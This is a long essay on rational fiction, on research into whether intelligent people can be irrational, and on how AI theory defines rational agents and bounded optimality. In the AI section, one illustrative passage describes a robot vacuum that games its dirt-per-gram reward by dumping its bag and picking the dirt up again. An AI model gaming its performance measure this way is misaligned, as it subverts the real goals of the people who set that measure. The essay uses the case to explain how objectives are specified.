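According to Fanlore, some critics find the definition of rational fiction too broad to mean anything, because all good stories need plausible characters and a consistent world. TV Tropes' *Rational Fic* says the criteria are not the same as those for good writing in general, and questions whether *The Lord of the Rings* would have been better with a clearly explained system of magic. This seems right, since many excellent books never explain how anyone reached a decision.

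### Characters who are cleverer than their authors

An ordinary writer can invent Mara's reasoning, but a character far more intelligent than the writer is harder to write. *Vinge law* reproduces a passage in which the science-fiction author Vernor Vinge describes this problem. He never wrote the sequel he had in mind to his story "Bookworm, Run!", which would have been about the first human with amplified intelligence. He once tried something similar, but the editor John W. Campbell rejected it with a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that writers should keep superhuman characters offstage, or write about them as children, in disguise, or after they have become senile.

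Yudkowsky argues that characters can't be significantly smarter than their authors, a principle he calls Vinge's Law. For example, if you could predict every move that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would make, you could play as well as it does by making those moves yourself. A weaker player can be confident that Deep Blue will win, but can't say how. Similarly, a novelist can easily write that a genius outwits everyone, but still has to think of what the character does.

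Classics of Science Fiction's *If we cant imagine human superintelligence can we describe it in fiction* (2025) calls Campbell's view silly, because his own magazine had described space travel decades before NASA existed. The comparison holds for describing a superhuman mind from outside, since a writer can describe a space flight without knowing how to build a rocket. It is less convincing for the character's decisions, because a writer who shows the character's plan has to work it out, and readers can find flaws in it.

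Still, writers have some advantages over their characters. The science-fiction author Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. Yudkowsky lists three more, all of which helped Mara. Her author could mention the new stove in an earlier chapter, so the solution was ready when she needed it. Her author also chose a puzzle she could solve, in which the sick guests all slept in places that pointed to the cause. When Mara had a good idea, her author could declare it correct, whereas real doctors have many good ideas that turn out to be wrong.

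These devices have limits. Niven still found superhumanly intelligent characters very hard to write, because taking extra time lets an author make a character think faster, but not have ideas the author couldn't have had. Yudkowsky also insists that a writer "cannot get something for nothing", and blames Hollywood's unconvincing geniuses on scriptwriters who try to avoid thinking.

Hindsight can also ruin a character's reasoning. Mara's author knows about the stove from the start, and might have her give fumes a 90% chance before she has asked any questions. She would look brilliant in this scene, but a real doctor who formed such strong hunches on so little evidence would be as overconfident as Ada. One reader, commenting on Yudkowsky's *How to Write Deep Characters*, praised *Methods of Rationality* for avoiding this fault, which he called "omniscience leakage". Each character in it makes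 decisions based only on what that character could know.

R. Scott Bakker's *The Prince of Nothing*, a fantasy trilogy, shows how hard it is to write a superhuman mind that readers can learn from. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, the blogger Scott Alexander recommended it because the hero, Kellhus, has trained in methods of reasoning that the books partly explain. Others complained that Kellhus catches arrows, reads thoughts from people's faces and usually wins by fighting. Alexander accepted this, but said the later parts, where Kellhus turns to politics and persuasion, had helped him understand what a superintelligence might do.

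Vinge found another way round the problem in his Zones of Thought novels, where the laws of nature limit how intelligent anything can be, and the limit is lower towards the centre of the galaxy. He said in an interview with Strange Horizons that you can often spot where a science-fiction author has added something to keep the story intelligible.

Vinge's Law probably restricts a character's cognitive ability more than their rationality. A novelist who loses her temper and makes bad bets can write a heroine who does neither, because she has a year of drafts in which to notice the mistakes. But redrafting is unlikely to give her a mathematical proof that everyone else has failed to find. So a writer who wants a character to surpass them in some way will find it easier to make the character careful and well calibrated, like Ben, than convincingly brilliant.

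### Thorin at the hidden door

In Peter Jackson's film of *The Hobbit*, the dwarf king Thorin leads a dangerous expedition to a mountain with a hidden door. He has the key, and he knows from an old riddle that the keyhole will appear in the last light of one particular day. The sun sets, no keyhole appears, and Thorin drops the key and walks away. Bilbo, a hobbit travelling with the dwarves, stays behind and finds the keyhole by moonlight.

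Yudkowsky used the scene as an example of a character without a proper inner life. He wrote that he wouldn't have left, and neither would his readers. They would have waited for at least an hour, come back the next day in case they had made a mistake, and tried again a year later.

In a long argument in the forum thread *Rationalist fiction discussion*, several participants thought that Yudkowsky had confused a convincing character with one whose choices he could endorse. Thorin is a proud king who expects destiny to welcome him, and he is prone to despair. When the door fails to open, he has two reasons to leave, because out of pride he thinks he looks ridiculous and in despair he believes the quest was always hopeless.

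One participant went further and argued that waiting made no sense. The door was supposed to open at an exact moment, which had passed. The dwarves could hardly camp there for a year either, because they had annoyed the neighbouring elves and promised the people of the nearby town a share of the treasure. On this view, someone who stays is relying on their knowledge of how such stories go.

Yudkowsky seems right about the hour. The dwarves have risked their lives to get there, and waiting another hour is easy, so even a 1% chance that they had misread the riddle would be enough reason to stay. The year is much more doubtful. But even if Thorin judges badly, the scene may be well written, because people judge badly when they are humiliated. Yudkowsky's level 1 combines having an inner life with pursuing one's goals sensibly, and Thorin has more of the first than the second.

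*On rationalist fiction* suggests, as a compromise, that a writer can let a character act against their own interests as long as readers have already seen the trait responsible. For example, a character whose anger will ruin a plan should lose their temper earlier in the story.

Another participant in the thread joked that a rational Thorin, knowing his faults, would have brought along a level-headed friend from outside his culture, perhaps a hobbit. This is a good reply to both sides, because Thorin's choice at the door was poor, but the earlier choice to bring a hobbit made up for it, and the expedition showed better judgement than its leader did.

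Thorin also nearly fits Yudkowsky's own advice in *How to Write Deep Characters*, which is to build a character from at least two parts with different ideals and let them conflict. Yudkowsky's Hermione is both a sensible girl who wants to keep her friends out of trouble and a starry-eyed heroine. He says neither part should be stupid, and in a character who is both deep and clever, both parts should be geniuses. Thorin's pride and despair conflict in much the same way, but he falls short of the advice because neither part reasons well about doors.

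The thread then turns to Luke Skywalker, who abandons his training in *The Empire Strikes Back* to rescue his friends and almost dies fighting Darth Vader. One participant took Yudkowsky's view to imply that this makes Luke a bad character. A defender of the genre replied with a version in which Luke finishes his training first. By the time he learns that Vader is his father, Luke is strong enough to kill him and has to decide whether he wants to. The suspense then comes from a conflict between Luke's goals rather than from a mistake. A later post in *Rationalist fiction discussion* suggests that a storyteller as talented as George Lucas could make such a film just as good. The defender also conceded that not every character needs good judgement, and asked only that there be room for stories about people who have it.

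### Too much reasoning

A story in which everyone always reasons well would be unrealistic. *On rationalist fiction* points out that thinking clearly depends partly on having enough time, energy and food, and on not being under great stress. Thinking well in worse conditions is a rare skill that takes practice. Such a story could also become predictable, like a board game between two perfect players, so the post recommends that characters occasionally make a decision without thinking it through, as long as it isn't obviously stupid.

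Perfect caution can be dull as well. TV Tropes mentions an episode of the comedy *Community* in which Abed, a student obsessed with films, tells a horror story about a couple who explain why they shouldn't do any of the things that get people killed in horror films, and then don't do them. Nothing happens to the couple, and Abed's friends hate the story.

Some critics also complain that in rationalist fiction, being rational means never being wrong. One participant in *Rationalist fiction discussion* objects that good reasoners have to explore ideas that fail and know when to stop exploring. Galef made the same point about Spock and the time and effort of gathering information. Someone who spends 260 hours looking for a route that saves an hour on each of 250 journeys to work has lost ten hours. A realistic good reasoner will therefore often settle for a decent answer and sometimes miss a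 better one. r/rational's criteria allow this, so the complaint applies to particular stories more than to the genre.

Another objection is that rational fiction is not new. Edgar Allan Poe called "The Murders in the Rue Morgue", usually considered the first modern detective story, a tale of ratiocination, or reasoning. In the 1920s the crime writer S. S. Van Dine told detective novelists to leave out atmosphere and "subtly worked-out character analyses" because he thought they slowed down the solution. Critics of rational fiction now complain about stories that seem to follow his advice. *On rationalist fiction* adds that Japanese series such as *Spiral* and *Umineko* had already pitted highly rational heroes against highly rational opponents, and accuses Yudkowsky of claiming to have invented a thriving genre.

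Yudkowsky is more modest than that in his 2009 essay, where he credits van Vogt and Stiegler and asks readers to suggest books he has missed. A battle of wits needn't teach a technique, but r/rational's criteria for rational fiction don't require one, and a good detective novel could meet most of those criteria.

But detective fiction makes reasoning easier than it is in real life. If a fictional detective finds a cigarette of a brand the victim didn't smoke, it will turn out to matter. In a real investigation it may have nothing to do with the crime, and much of the skill is working out which facts to ignore. A writer could show this skill by giving Mara a few clues that lead nowhere, such as a guest's illness the week before.

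*On rationalist fiction* calls it presumptuous to offer a character's thoughts as a model of rationality, and suggests treating them instead as exercises from which the author learns as much as the reader. It also advises against science lessons in stories, though Yudkowsky allows them when the plot provides a reason. Many characters have no reason to be good at teaching, and a lesson tends to feel out of place when the character giving it would normally be fleeing danger.

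A story with a lesson may also be unfair to the other side. One commenter on *How to Write Deep Characters* said nobody in *Methods of Rationality* makes a compelling case against rationality. Yudkowsky's best example of fairness is a moral argument between Harry and Dumbledore, the headmaster. He says readers split almost evenly over who was right. But Harry and Dumbledore disagree about what is worth doing, and a reader could take either side while agreeing with Harry about how to think.

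## Can a person be intelligent without being rational?

Ada, who solves puzzles quickly but is 95% sure of every delivery, has what Stanovich calls dysrationalia. He modeled the word on "dyslexia" and defines it as an inability to think and behave rationally despite adequate intelligence. Few psychologists would deny that some people fit this description, but they disagree about how common such people are and whether "rationality" refers to one trait, several, or just cognitive ability measured with different questions.

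### From the first answer to the right one

Stanovich starts from dual-process theory, which divides thinking into two types. Type 1 processes are fast and automatic, and need little attention. Type 2 processes are slow and take effort. Evans and Stanovich (2013) note that many writers have drawn this distinction, often independently. Stanovich then divides Type 2 thinking into the capacity to hold back an automatic answer and simulate alternatives to it, and the disposition to start doing so unprompted. Intelligence tests measure the capacity but reveal little about the disposition, because everyone who takes one already knows to think hard.

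Stanovich gives an example in Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought* (2009). A disease affects one person in 1,000. A test always detects it, but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. If someone picked at random tests positive, how likely are they to have the disease?

The most common answer is 95%, but the right answer is about 2%. Of 1,000 people, one has the disease and tests positive. About 50 of the other 999 test positive too, so only one in 51 of the people with a positive result is ill. Stanovich's model has four parts, and a person can go wrong at each of them:

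1. The automatic answer. "95%" comes to mind at once, probably because a 5% error rate sounds like 95% accuracy. A doctor who interprets such tests every day may automatically ask how rare the disease is, and then the first answer will be roughly right.
2. The disposition to check. Everyone else has to suspect their first answer and decide to think again. A brilliant person who sees no need to will say 95%.
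3. The capacity to override. Thinking again means setting 95% aside and imagining the 1,000 people, while keeping track of who is ill and who is healthy. Somebody who is tired or easily distracted may lose track and go back to their first answer.
4. The rules. Someone who has never learned that the rarity of a disease matters can think hard for ten minutes and still say 95%. Stanovich calls this kind of knowledge "mindware", a term he took from the psychologist David Perkins. The mindware for this problem is Bayes' rule, which Mara used at the inn, or some rough equivalent.

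Intelligence tests are a fairly direct measure of the capacity to override intuitive responses. Scores should also correlate somewhat with mindware, the learned rules people reason with, since quick learners pick up more of them. But Stanovich points out that intelligent people can go through school without anyone teaching them to reason about probability.

Another puzzle shows why he separates the disposition from the capacity. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? More than 80% of people say they can't tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married. But the answer is yes either way, because if she is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Most people can work this out once they know they have to consider both possibilities, for example because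 the experimenter has removed the option "cannot be determined". Stanovich and his colleagues found that people with high IQs are only slightly more likely than others to do it unprompted.

Able people may do well because they have better intuitions, rather than by overriding bad ones as the model suggests. Thompson (2018) gave 224 people problems in which a stereotype pointed to one answer and the statistics to another, and asked them to judge sometimes by the stereotype and sometimes by the statistics. Among people with high cognitive capacity, the statistics interfered with judging by the stereotype, while among people with low capacity, the stereotype interfered with judging by the statistics. A strict deadline, which should have left little time for overriding anything, did not change this pattern. Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality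 and intelligence*, suggest that abler people may have practised probabilistic reasoning until it became automatic. That would fit the model, since the doctor who interprets tests every day has done the same, but it means that ability can lead to right answers without any overriding at the time.

The disposition is also hard to measure by itself. Researchers usually test it with questions like this one: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so how much is the ball? Many people, including large numbers of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard, say 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. Because the sum is so easy, psychologists have generally blamed the mistake on a failure to check. But Attali and Bar-Hillel (2020) compared such questions with ordinary maths problems that have no tempting wrong answer and found that the two measured almost exactly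 the same thing, so the bat-and-ball question may mostly test mathematical ability.

I would not drop the model because of these problems, since it is a sensible list of the ways clever people go wrong. But you can rarely tell from a wrong answer which of them happened. Someone who says 95% may not have checked, may have lost track or may never have heard of Bayes' rule.

### When ability helps and when it doesn't

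*On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reports seven studies in which many well-known biases did not correlate with cognitive ability. These included the framing effect, where people choose differently when the same facts are worded differently, and the sunk-cost effect, where people persist with something because of what they have already spent on it.

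Stanovich and West did find that some other biases correlated with cognitive ability. More able people were less prone to probability matching, for example. If a biased coin lands heads 70% of the time, many people guess heads on about 70% of tosses, which makes them right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Guessing heads every time would make them right 70% of the time.

The correlations with intelligence that do appear are modest. Stanovich and West put them at roughly 0.20 to 0.35 for tasks in probabilistic and scientific reasoning, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

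Whether intelligence protects people from bias seems to depend heavily on the design of the experiment. Suppose researchers test whether people prefer a treatment that "saves 90% of patients" to one that "loses 10%". In a within-subjects design, each person sees both descriptions, and a quick thinker may notice that they mean the same and give matching answers. In a between-subjects design, each group sees only one description, so even people who are good at overriding their intuitions have no cue to do so. In designs of this kind, susceptibility to framing, anchoring and base-rate neglect is largely independent of intelligence. Daniel Kahneman, who did much of the early research on biases, thought that much of life resembles a between-subjects experiment. A patient, for example, usually hears one description of a treatment, from one doctor.

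Some caution is warranted because a between-subjects design gives no individual a bias score. Researchers have to compare the gap between the two versions among high scorers with the same gap among low scorers. Detecting a difference between two gaps takes many more participants than detecting one gap, so researchers could easily miss a weak relation with ability.

Most of the participants were also university students, who vary less in ability than the general population, and this lowers correlations. If ability and some rational skill correlate at 0.5 in the whole population, but students vary only 60% as much in ability, the correlation among students will be about 0.33. Stanovich and West accept this point, but argue that even after correction, their correlations would allow large discrepancies.

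### The dangerous car

Myside bias is the tendency to judge evidence and arguments in a way that favours one's own side. To test it, Stanovich and West told one group of Americans that a certain German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and asked whether the United States should ban its sale. They told another group that the figure was for the Ford Explorer, an American car, which was true, and asked whether Germany should ban its sale.

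| | German car in the US | American car in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Ban its sale | 78.4% | 51.4% |
| Keep it off the roads | 73.7% | 39.2% |

People above the median in intelligence showed as large a gap as people below it.

One could argue in the participants' defense that the two questions differ in more than whose car it is. Americans knew that the Explorer was legal at home, and might have inferred that its risks were tolerable. They might also have thought that Germany should decide which cars to allow on its roads. If so, part of the gap is reasonable, and we have no reason to expect intelligent people to show less of that part.

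Other experiments by Stanovich's group gave similar results. In one, students wrote down arguments on controversial issues, such as whether people should be allowed to sell their organs. They gave more arguments for their own side than against it, and the more able students favored their own side just as much as the others. In another, the researchers found this tendency, called myside bias, on 15 issues, and it was no smaller in the more able half of the sample on any of them.

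Intelligence does help when someone tells people what to guard against. For example, the conclusion of the argument "All things that are smoked are good for the health; cigarettes are smoked; therefore cigarettes are good for the health" is false, but it follows from the premises. When the instructions tell people to assume the premises and judge only the logic, more intelligent people do better. An intelligent person may therefore be able to set their opinions aside when a judge instructs a jury to do so, but never think to do it in ordinary conversation.

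### A test of rational thinking

Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak published a prototype test, the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART), in their book *The Rationality Quotient* (2016). According to the John Templeton Foundation, which funded the work, they wanted a different kind of tool rather than an improved IQ test.

The CART has 20 subtests. Some measure reasoning, for example about probabilities or experiments, and others measure knowledge, such as financial literacy. Four measure "contaminated mindware", meaning beliefs that make thinking worse, such as superstitions. Four other questionnaires measure thinking dispositions but don't count towards the score. The test doesn't assess people's goals, so Parfit's man who ignores future Tuesdays could score very well.

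In an interview with Hale (2016), in *Rationality Quotient*, Stanovich gave the correlations of several subtests with intelligence:

| Subtest | Correlation |
|---|---|
| probabilistic reasoning, scientific reasoning, reflection versus intuition, financial literacy | about 0.50 or higher |
| avoiding overconfidence | 0.38 |
| avoiding myside bias | 0.38 |
| rejecting conspiracy theories | 0.34 |
| resisting framing effects | 0.28 |
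| working out expected value | 0.21 |
| waiting for a larger reward | 0.06 |

Ada's main fault is overconfidence, and a figure of 0.38 is low enough to allow for many people like her. The figure for myside bias is more surprising, because two years earlier Stanovich and West had called this bias virtually independent of intelligence. The CART measures it by how far people's ratings of arguments follow their prior opinions. The car experiment used a different method and got a different result, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on either.

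According to a blogger's *Notes on The Rationality Quotient* (2017), the three psychologists gave the full test, which takes up to three hours, to 350 paid volunteers in a laboratory and 397 people on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. Total scores correlated with cognitive ability at 0.69. Among 372 university students who took a shorter version, the correlation was 0.50. The shorter version uses 11 of the subtests, according to *Associations among the Subtests*, a chapter of the book.

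A correlation of 0.69 is much higher than readers of Stanovich's earlier work would have expected. In 2009 he had reported 0.20 to 0.30 for avoiding lazy thinking and 0.25 to 0.35 for mindware. But these numbers are compatible, because adding up many subtests cancels out much of what is peculiar to each one and keeps what they share. Suppose that 20 subtests each correlate at 0.35 with ability and at 0.2 with each other. Their total will correlate with ability at

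(20 × 0.35) ÷ √(20 + 20 × 19 × 0.2) = 0.71.

A person's intelligence can be a good guide to their total score on a test of rationality without reliably predicting any particular weakness. Whether to count intelligence and rationality as one trait or two therefore depends partly on whether someone wants to know the total or a specific weakness. An employer hiring a fund manager, for example, might care a great deal about overconfidence and not at all about belief in astrology.

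### How much is left over?

The square of the correlation between two measures is the proportion of variation they share. A correlation of 0.7 gives 0.49, so about half of the variation in rationality scores has no linear relation to intelligence scores.

Some of that half is noise, though. People guess, misread questions and have bad days, which lowers the correlation between any two tests. A test's reliability measures how free it is from noise, and a test with no noise has a reliability of 1. The observed correlation is about the true correlation times the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities.

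Measurement noise can make the correlation between intelligence and rationality look much weaker than it is, as Burgoyne and colleagues' data show. In one of their tests, people read a description that suited the stereotype of a man. They were told that the person described had been drawn at random from a group of, say, 996 women and 4 men, and were asked which sex the person was more likely to be. (The answer is a woman, unless the description fits men at least 249 times better than women.) This test had a reliability of only 0.46, and its observed correlation with a standard test of abstract reasoning, which had a reliability of 0.81, was 0.33. Correcting for noise raises the correlation to 0.33 ÷ √(0.46 × 0.81) = 0.54. Many of the low correlations in this field come from tests with only a few questions, so they probably make intelligence and rationality look more separate than they are.

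Measurement noise can't fully explain why cognitive biases correlate weakly with intelligence and with each other. Teovanović, Knežević and Stankov (2015), in *Individual differences in cognitive biases*, gave 243 undergraduates new tests of seven biases, including anchoring, overconfidence and the sunk-cost effect. Teovanović (2016), in *Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, explains that the team used dozens of questions for most biases to make the tests more reliable. All but one of the tests had a reliability above 0.70. Even so, the biases correlated with intelligence at less than 0.25, and with each other at less than 0.20. With reliabilities of 0.70, correcting for noise would raise a correlation of 0.20 only to 0.29.

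This result supports Stanovich's claim that biases are largely separate from intelligence, but it casts doubt on the "rationality quotient" in his book's title. The biases were also largely separate from each other, so someone who ignores base rates may be quite good at abandoning failed projects. There may be no general factor for a single quotient to measure, in which case people would learn much less about themselves from it than from an IQ score.

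Burgoyne and colleagues gave ten tests of cognitive ability and four of rationality to 331 people aged 18 to 35 from Georgia Tech and the Atlanta area, about half of whom had not been to college. They then estimated latent variables, which capture what a group of tests has in common and are, in theory, free of noise. The latent variables for intelligence and rationality correlated at 0.54, so they shared 29% of their variation. A model that treated the two as the same thing fitted the data significantly worse. The rationality tests still had something in common after the researchers removed the influence of general intelligence.

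Part of the link between rationality and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, seems to come from attention. The researchers measured how well people could hold back an automatic response, such as looking towards a flashing asterisk. When they controlled for this ability, the correlation fell from 0.56 to 0.32. This gives some support to Stanovich's view that good reasoning often requires overriding an automatic answer.

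There are two reasons to be cautious about the 0.54. The shared factor came mostly from two tests of probabilistic reasoning, and the researchers acknowledge that the rationality tests may have gone together partly because their questions had a similar format. They also had to drop one of the four tests, because people who did well on everything else did worse on it. That test asked for probabilities like the one in the disease problem. In one question, the right answer was 67%. Someone who ignored the base rate would say 99.5% and be off by 32.5 points, while someone who guessed 50% would be off by only 17. So the scoring may have given people who understood half of the problem lower marks than people who guessed.

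*Normative responding on cognitive bias tasks* (Erceg, Galić and Bubić, 2022) reaches a conclusion between these two results. Its two studies found some evidence for a weak rationality factor, which numeracy and actively open-minded thinking mostly explain. Actively open-minded thinking is a willingness to look for evidence against one's own view and to change one's mind. Numeracy is close to what intelligence tests measure, but open-mindedness is much closer to Stanovich's disposition to check. In the CART samples, too, self-reported open-mindedness predicted people's total scores better than their scores on the SAT, the American university entrance test. But an earlier study cited by Burgoyne and colleagues found that thinking dispositions explained only another 3% of the variation in rationality after SAT scores, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

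The correlations can also be turned into a rough estimate of how many intelligent people are irrational. If both traits follow a bell curve, these are the shares of people at two levels of IQ who would be below average in rationality:

| Correlation | IQ of 115 | IQ of 130 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (a typical single skill) | 38% | 26% |
| 0.54 (Burgoyne and colleagues) | 26% | 10% |
| 0.7 (total CART score) | 16% | 2.5% |

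Going by the last row, people with an IQ of 130 are rarely below average in rationality overall. Going by the first row, about a quarter of them are below average in any given skill, and since there are many skills, most of them probably have at least one such weakness. This seems to fit everyday experience, in which clever people are often foolish about something but seldom about everything.

### Stanovich's replies, and Sternberg's objection

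The CART takes three hours and correlates at 0.69 with a much shorter test, so an obvious complaint is that nobody needs it. Stanovich told Hale that he and his colleagues wanted to measure rational thinking in its own right, because people value what they measure. They were not trying to make a better intelligence test or to predict anything beyond what IQ predicts. According to *Notes on The Rationality Quotient*, they would even be happy to learn that the CART measures only intelligence, since questions about risk and money are more obviously useful than questions about obscure words.

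This is a reasonable defence of the test, but it weakens the case that the two traits are separate. If the CART measured only intelligence, dysrationalia would mostly be measurement error. A better defence would show that rationality tests predict things that intelligence tests don't, and there is some evidence that they do. Burgoyne and colleagues cite research by Wändi Bruine de Bruin and others on decision-making competence, which correlated at 0.61 with a test of abstract reasoning. People with low competence still reported more bad outcomes in their lives after the researchers controlled for fluid intelligence.

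The book also compares dysrationalia with dyslexia. Reading comprehension correlates with IQ at 0.6 to 0.7, yet people still find it useful to have a word for someone who is intelligent but reads badly. The comparison shows that a high correlation is no reason to abandon a concept. It is a weaker argument for dysrationalia itself, because in Stanovich's own model dysrationalia has several unrelated causes, and a person who needs a statistics course has little in common with one who needs to slow down.

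The blogger worries instead that the CART may be too easy to recognise as a test. Anyone with the relevant education can see which questions call for Bayes' rule, but they may not notice when a situation in their own life calls for it. If so, the CART measures what people can do more than what they usually do, and its correlation with intelligence overstates how rational intelligent people are in practice.

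Robert Sternberg, a psychologist who favours a broad concept of intelligence, raised a more basic objection in the 1990s, soon after Stanovich introduced the word "dysrationalia". Stanovich had cited a survey of Canadian members of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, in which 44% believed in astrology, 51% in biorhythms and 56% in visitors from outer space. Sternberg replied that nobody had conclusively proved any of these beliefs false, so holding them was not evidence of irrationality.

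As a general standard, this seems too lenient. A belief can fit the evidence badly even if nobody has conclusively disproved it. Nobody can prove that Ada's next delivery will be late, but she is still wrong to be 95% sure that it will be on time. Sternberg has a stronger point if he means that somebody has to decide which beliefs count as irrational. The CART's subtests on superstition and conspiracy theories required such decisions. To be fair, they include theories popular on the left and on the right, but such a test will always depend more on its writers' judgement than a question about a bat and a ball does.

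Stanovich and Sternberg also disagree about how broadly to define "intelligence". Sternberg wants it to include practical and creative abilities. Stanovich thinks this backfires, because most people associate the word with IQ, so calling more abilities "intelligence" only adds to the prestige of IQ tests.

### What good forecasters have in common

Forecasting tournaments avoid the problem of who decides what is rational, because researchers can check each forecast against what happened. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Barbara Mellers and colleagues (2015) studied 743 volunteers who made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events in world politics over two years. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, as in the example of Ada and Ben. Some people were consistently better than others, which suggests that their success was not only luck.

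Forecasters with greater cognitive ability, as measured by tests of reasoning, tended to be more accurate, even though the volunteers as a group were already above average in intelligence. Political knowledge and actively open-minded thinking also predicted accuracy.

Training also made people more accurate. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to take a short course in probabilistic reasoning, or to work in teams that shared information and discussed their reasons. Both groups did better than people who had neither. Random assignment makes this better evidence of causation than the correlations with ability or open-mindedness. The result also supports Stanovich's claim that some of what intelligent people lack is mindware, which they can learn fairly quickly.

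The best forecasters also put in more effort, spending longer on each question and updating their forecasts more often. Frequent updating was an especially strong predictor of accuracy, partly because a forecast made a week before an event can use news that wasn't available three months before. People who enjoy forecasting and are good at it may also choose to update more.

The tournament can't show how well intelligence predicts judgement in the general population, because its volunteers were unusually able and keen. But it does suggest that Ada is missing the habit of revising her forecasts. Her quickness would be an advantage in a tournament, and she could learn in an afternoon to look up how often deliveries arrive on time, but she would still have to go back to her forecasts each week and change them when deliveries were late.

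## How does AI theory define intelligence, and does it leave room for rationality?

Most AI theorists define intelligence by how well an agent acts, so their definitions cover much of what Stanovich calls rationality. Jon Doyle proposed in 1983 that AI should be the computational study of rational behaviour. Russell and Subramanian observe in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that this effectively equates rational behaviour with intelligence.

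AI could have followed the psychologists instead. In 1973 Allen Newell, one of the field's founders, described its aim as building machines that do well on intelligence tests and other tests of mental ability. Few people now remember this approach, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, researchers took it quite seriously for a while, and it was behind ANALOGY (1968), a program that solved geometric puzzles like those in IQ tests. ANALOGY could do one of the things Ada is good at, but it couldn't have placed a bet.

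### The rational agent

A much more influential approach comes from the field's best-known textbook, *Artificial Intelligence* (Russell and Norvig, 1995). It starts from the idea of a rational agent, meaning one that does the right thing. An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot, a chess program or a person. The right thing depends on a performance measure, a standard of success that somebody sets for the agent. At each moment, a rational agent picks the action with the best expected performance, given everything it has perceived and whatever it knew to begin with.

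The word "expected" means that bad luck doesn't count against the agent. In the textbook's example, someone sees an old friend across an empty street and starts to cross. A cargo door falls off an airliner overhead and crushes him. He was unlucky, but crossing was still rational.

Someone who crossed a road without looking couldn't defend himself by saying that he had perceived no traffic. Looking was an action he could have taken, and it would have made him much safer with almost no effort. A rational agent therefore has to gather information when it is worth having, as Mara did when she asked about the bedrooms.

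The theory takes the performance measure as given, even if it is silly. Suppose a designer gives a robot vacuum cleaner a point for every gram of dirt it picks up, and the robot can empty its own bag. Its best policy may be to empty the bag onto the carpet and pick the dirt up again. Most people would call this stupid, but the designer made the mistake by choosing a standard under which the robot's behavior is perfectly rational.

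A rational agent doesn't have to think in any particular way. Russell and Subramanian write that what counts at first is what the agent does, not what it thinks or even whether it thinks at all. A programmer could build a robot vacuum cleaner around a huge table that lists an action for every possible history of percepts. If the entries are right, the robot is rational, even though it never reasons.

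Stuart Russell went further in *Rationality and Intelligence* (1997), where he identified intelligence with rationality. In *Defining Intelligence* (2017), he still describes intelligence as the ability to act successfully. He thinks learning quickly and thinking correctly matter because they help people choose actions that are likely to achieve their objectives. On this view, Ada's quickness matters only as far as it improves her results.

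### A chess player on a clock

If intelligence is rationality, and rationality means always choosing the best action, then nothing that exists is intelligent. V(*f*, *E*, *U*) is the expected score of an agent that follows the policy *f* in the environments *E*, under the performance measure *U*. A perfectly rational agent follows a policy that maximizes V. This formula leaves out the time it takes to work out what to do.

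Take a chess player who has ten minutes left for the rest of the game and loses if her clock runs out. Russell distinguishes four notions of rationality, and each would have her play differently:

- Perfect rationality: she plays the best move immediately, every time. Nobody can do this, because finding the best move takes computation and computation takes time.
- Calculative rationality: she works out what the best move was when she started thinking, however long that takes. Russell and Subramanian say that a chess program of this kind may take 10⁵⁰ times too long, so on a clock it would lose every game.
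- Metalevel rationality: she makes the best possible use of her thinking time for this one move, then plays the move it leads to.
- Bounded optimality: she has the best habits of play that a brain like hers could have, judged by her results over all the games she will play.

AI researchers traditionally aimed at calculative rationality and then looked for ways to speed up their programs. Spock has a similar fault when he won't commit himself until he has all the information.

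To see how metalevel rationality works, suppose the player can move her knight, which she thinks gives her a 60% chance of winning, or sacrifice a rook. She thinks there is a 25% chance that the sacrifice is brilliant and would win 90% of the time, and a 75% chance that it is merely risky and would win 40% of the time. That averages 52.5%, so without further thought she should move the knight. But three minutes of analysis would tell her which kind of sacrifice it is. She could then play it if it is brilliant and move the knight if it isn't, which would give her a winning chance of

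0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 67.5%.

The analysis adds 7.5 percentage points, so she should do it if having three fewer minutes will subtract less than that later in the game.

Good players seem to do something like this without the arithmetic. Russell notes that a program can look ahead along billions of lines of play, while a person examines a few dozen at most and skips replies that no sensible opponent would make. He had programs choose their computations on the same principle, starting with those expected to improve the decision fastest, and he reports very good results.

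But working out that the analysis is worth 7.5 points also takes time. If it takes her four minutes, she would have done better to skip this calculation. Russell and Subramanian say this higher-level problem is often harder than choosing the move, and deciding whether to work on it would only add another layer of reasoning.

Their solution is to judge the program that makes the decisions rather than each decision. A program *P* is bounded optimal for a machine *M* if no other program that *M* can run has a higher V. As Russell points out, a finite machine can run only a finite number of programs, so at least one must do best. Unlike perfect rationality, bounded optimality is something a real agent could achieve. Russell and Subramanian proved that designers can construct such programs for a simple class of machines, and they illustrated the method with a model of an automatic mail sorter.

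A bounded optimal chess player will still make mistakes. She might have a habit of considering sacrifices only when she has more than five minutes left, which will sometimes make her miss a win. Russell concludes that it doesn't make sense to call a limited agent's action rational, and that one can only ask how the agent should be set up to do best on average. This is slightly too strong, because anyone with a good chess computer can say afterwards which move was best. But they can't fairly blame her for missing it unless they can name a better habit that her brain could have followed.

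The same defence may apply to some of the biases that Stanovich studies. Russell says that many people now reinterpret evidence of human irrationality as evidence of bounded optimality, because a program very well suited to human hardware would make the same mistakes people do. He adds that one can show this by making enough assumptions, which is a reason to be suspicious, since someone free to choose both the brain's limits and the environment it faces could excuse almost any mistake.

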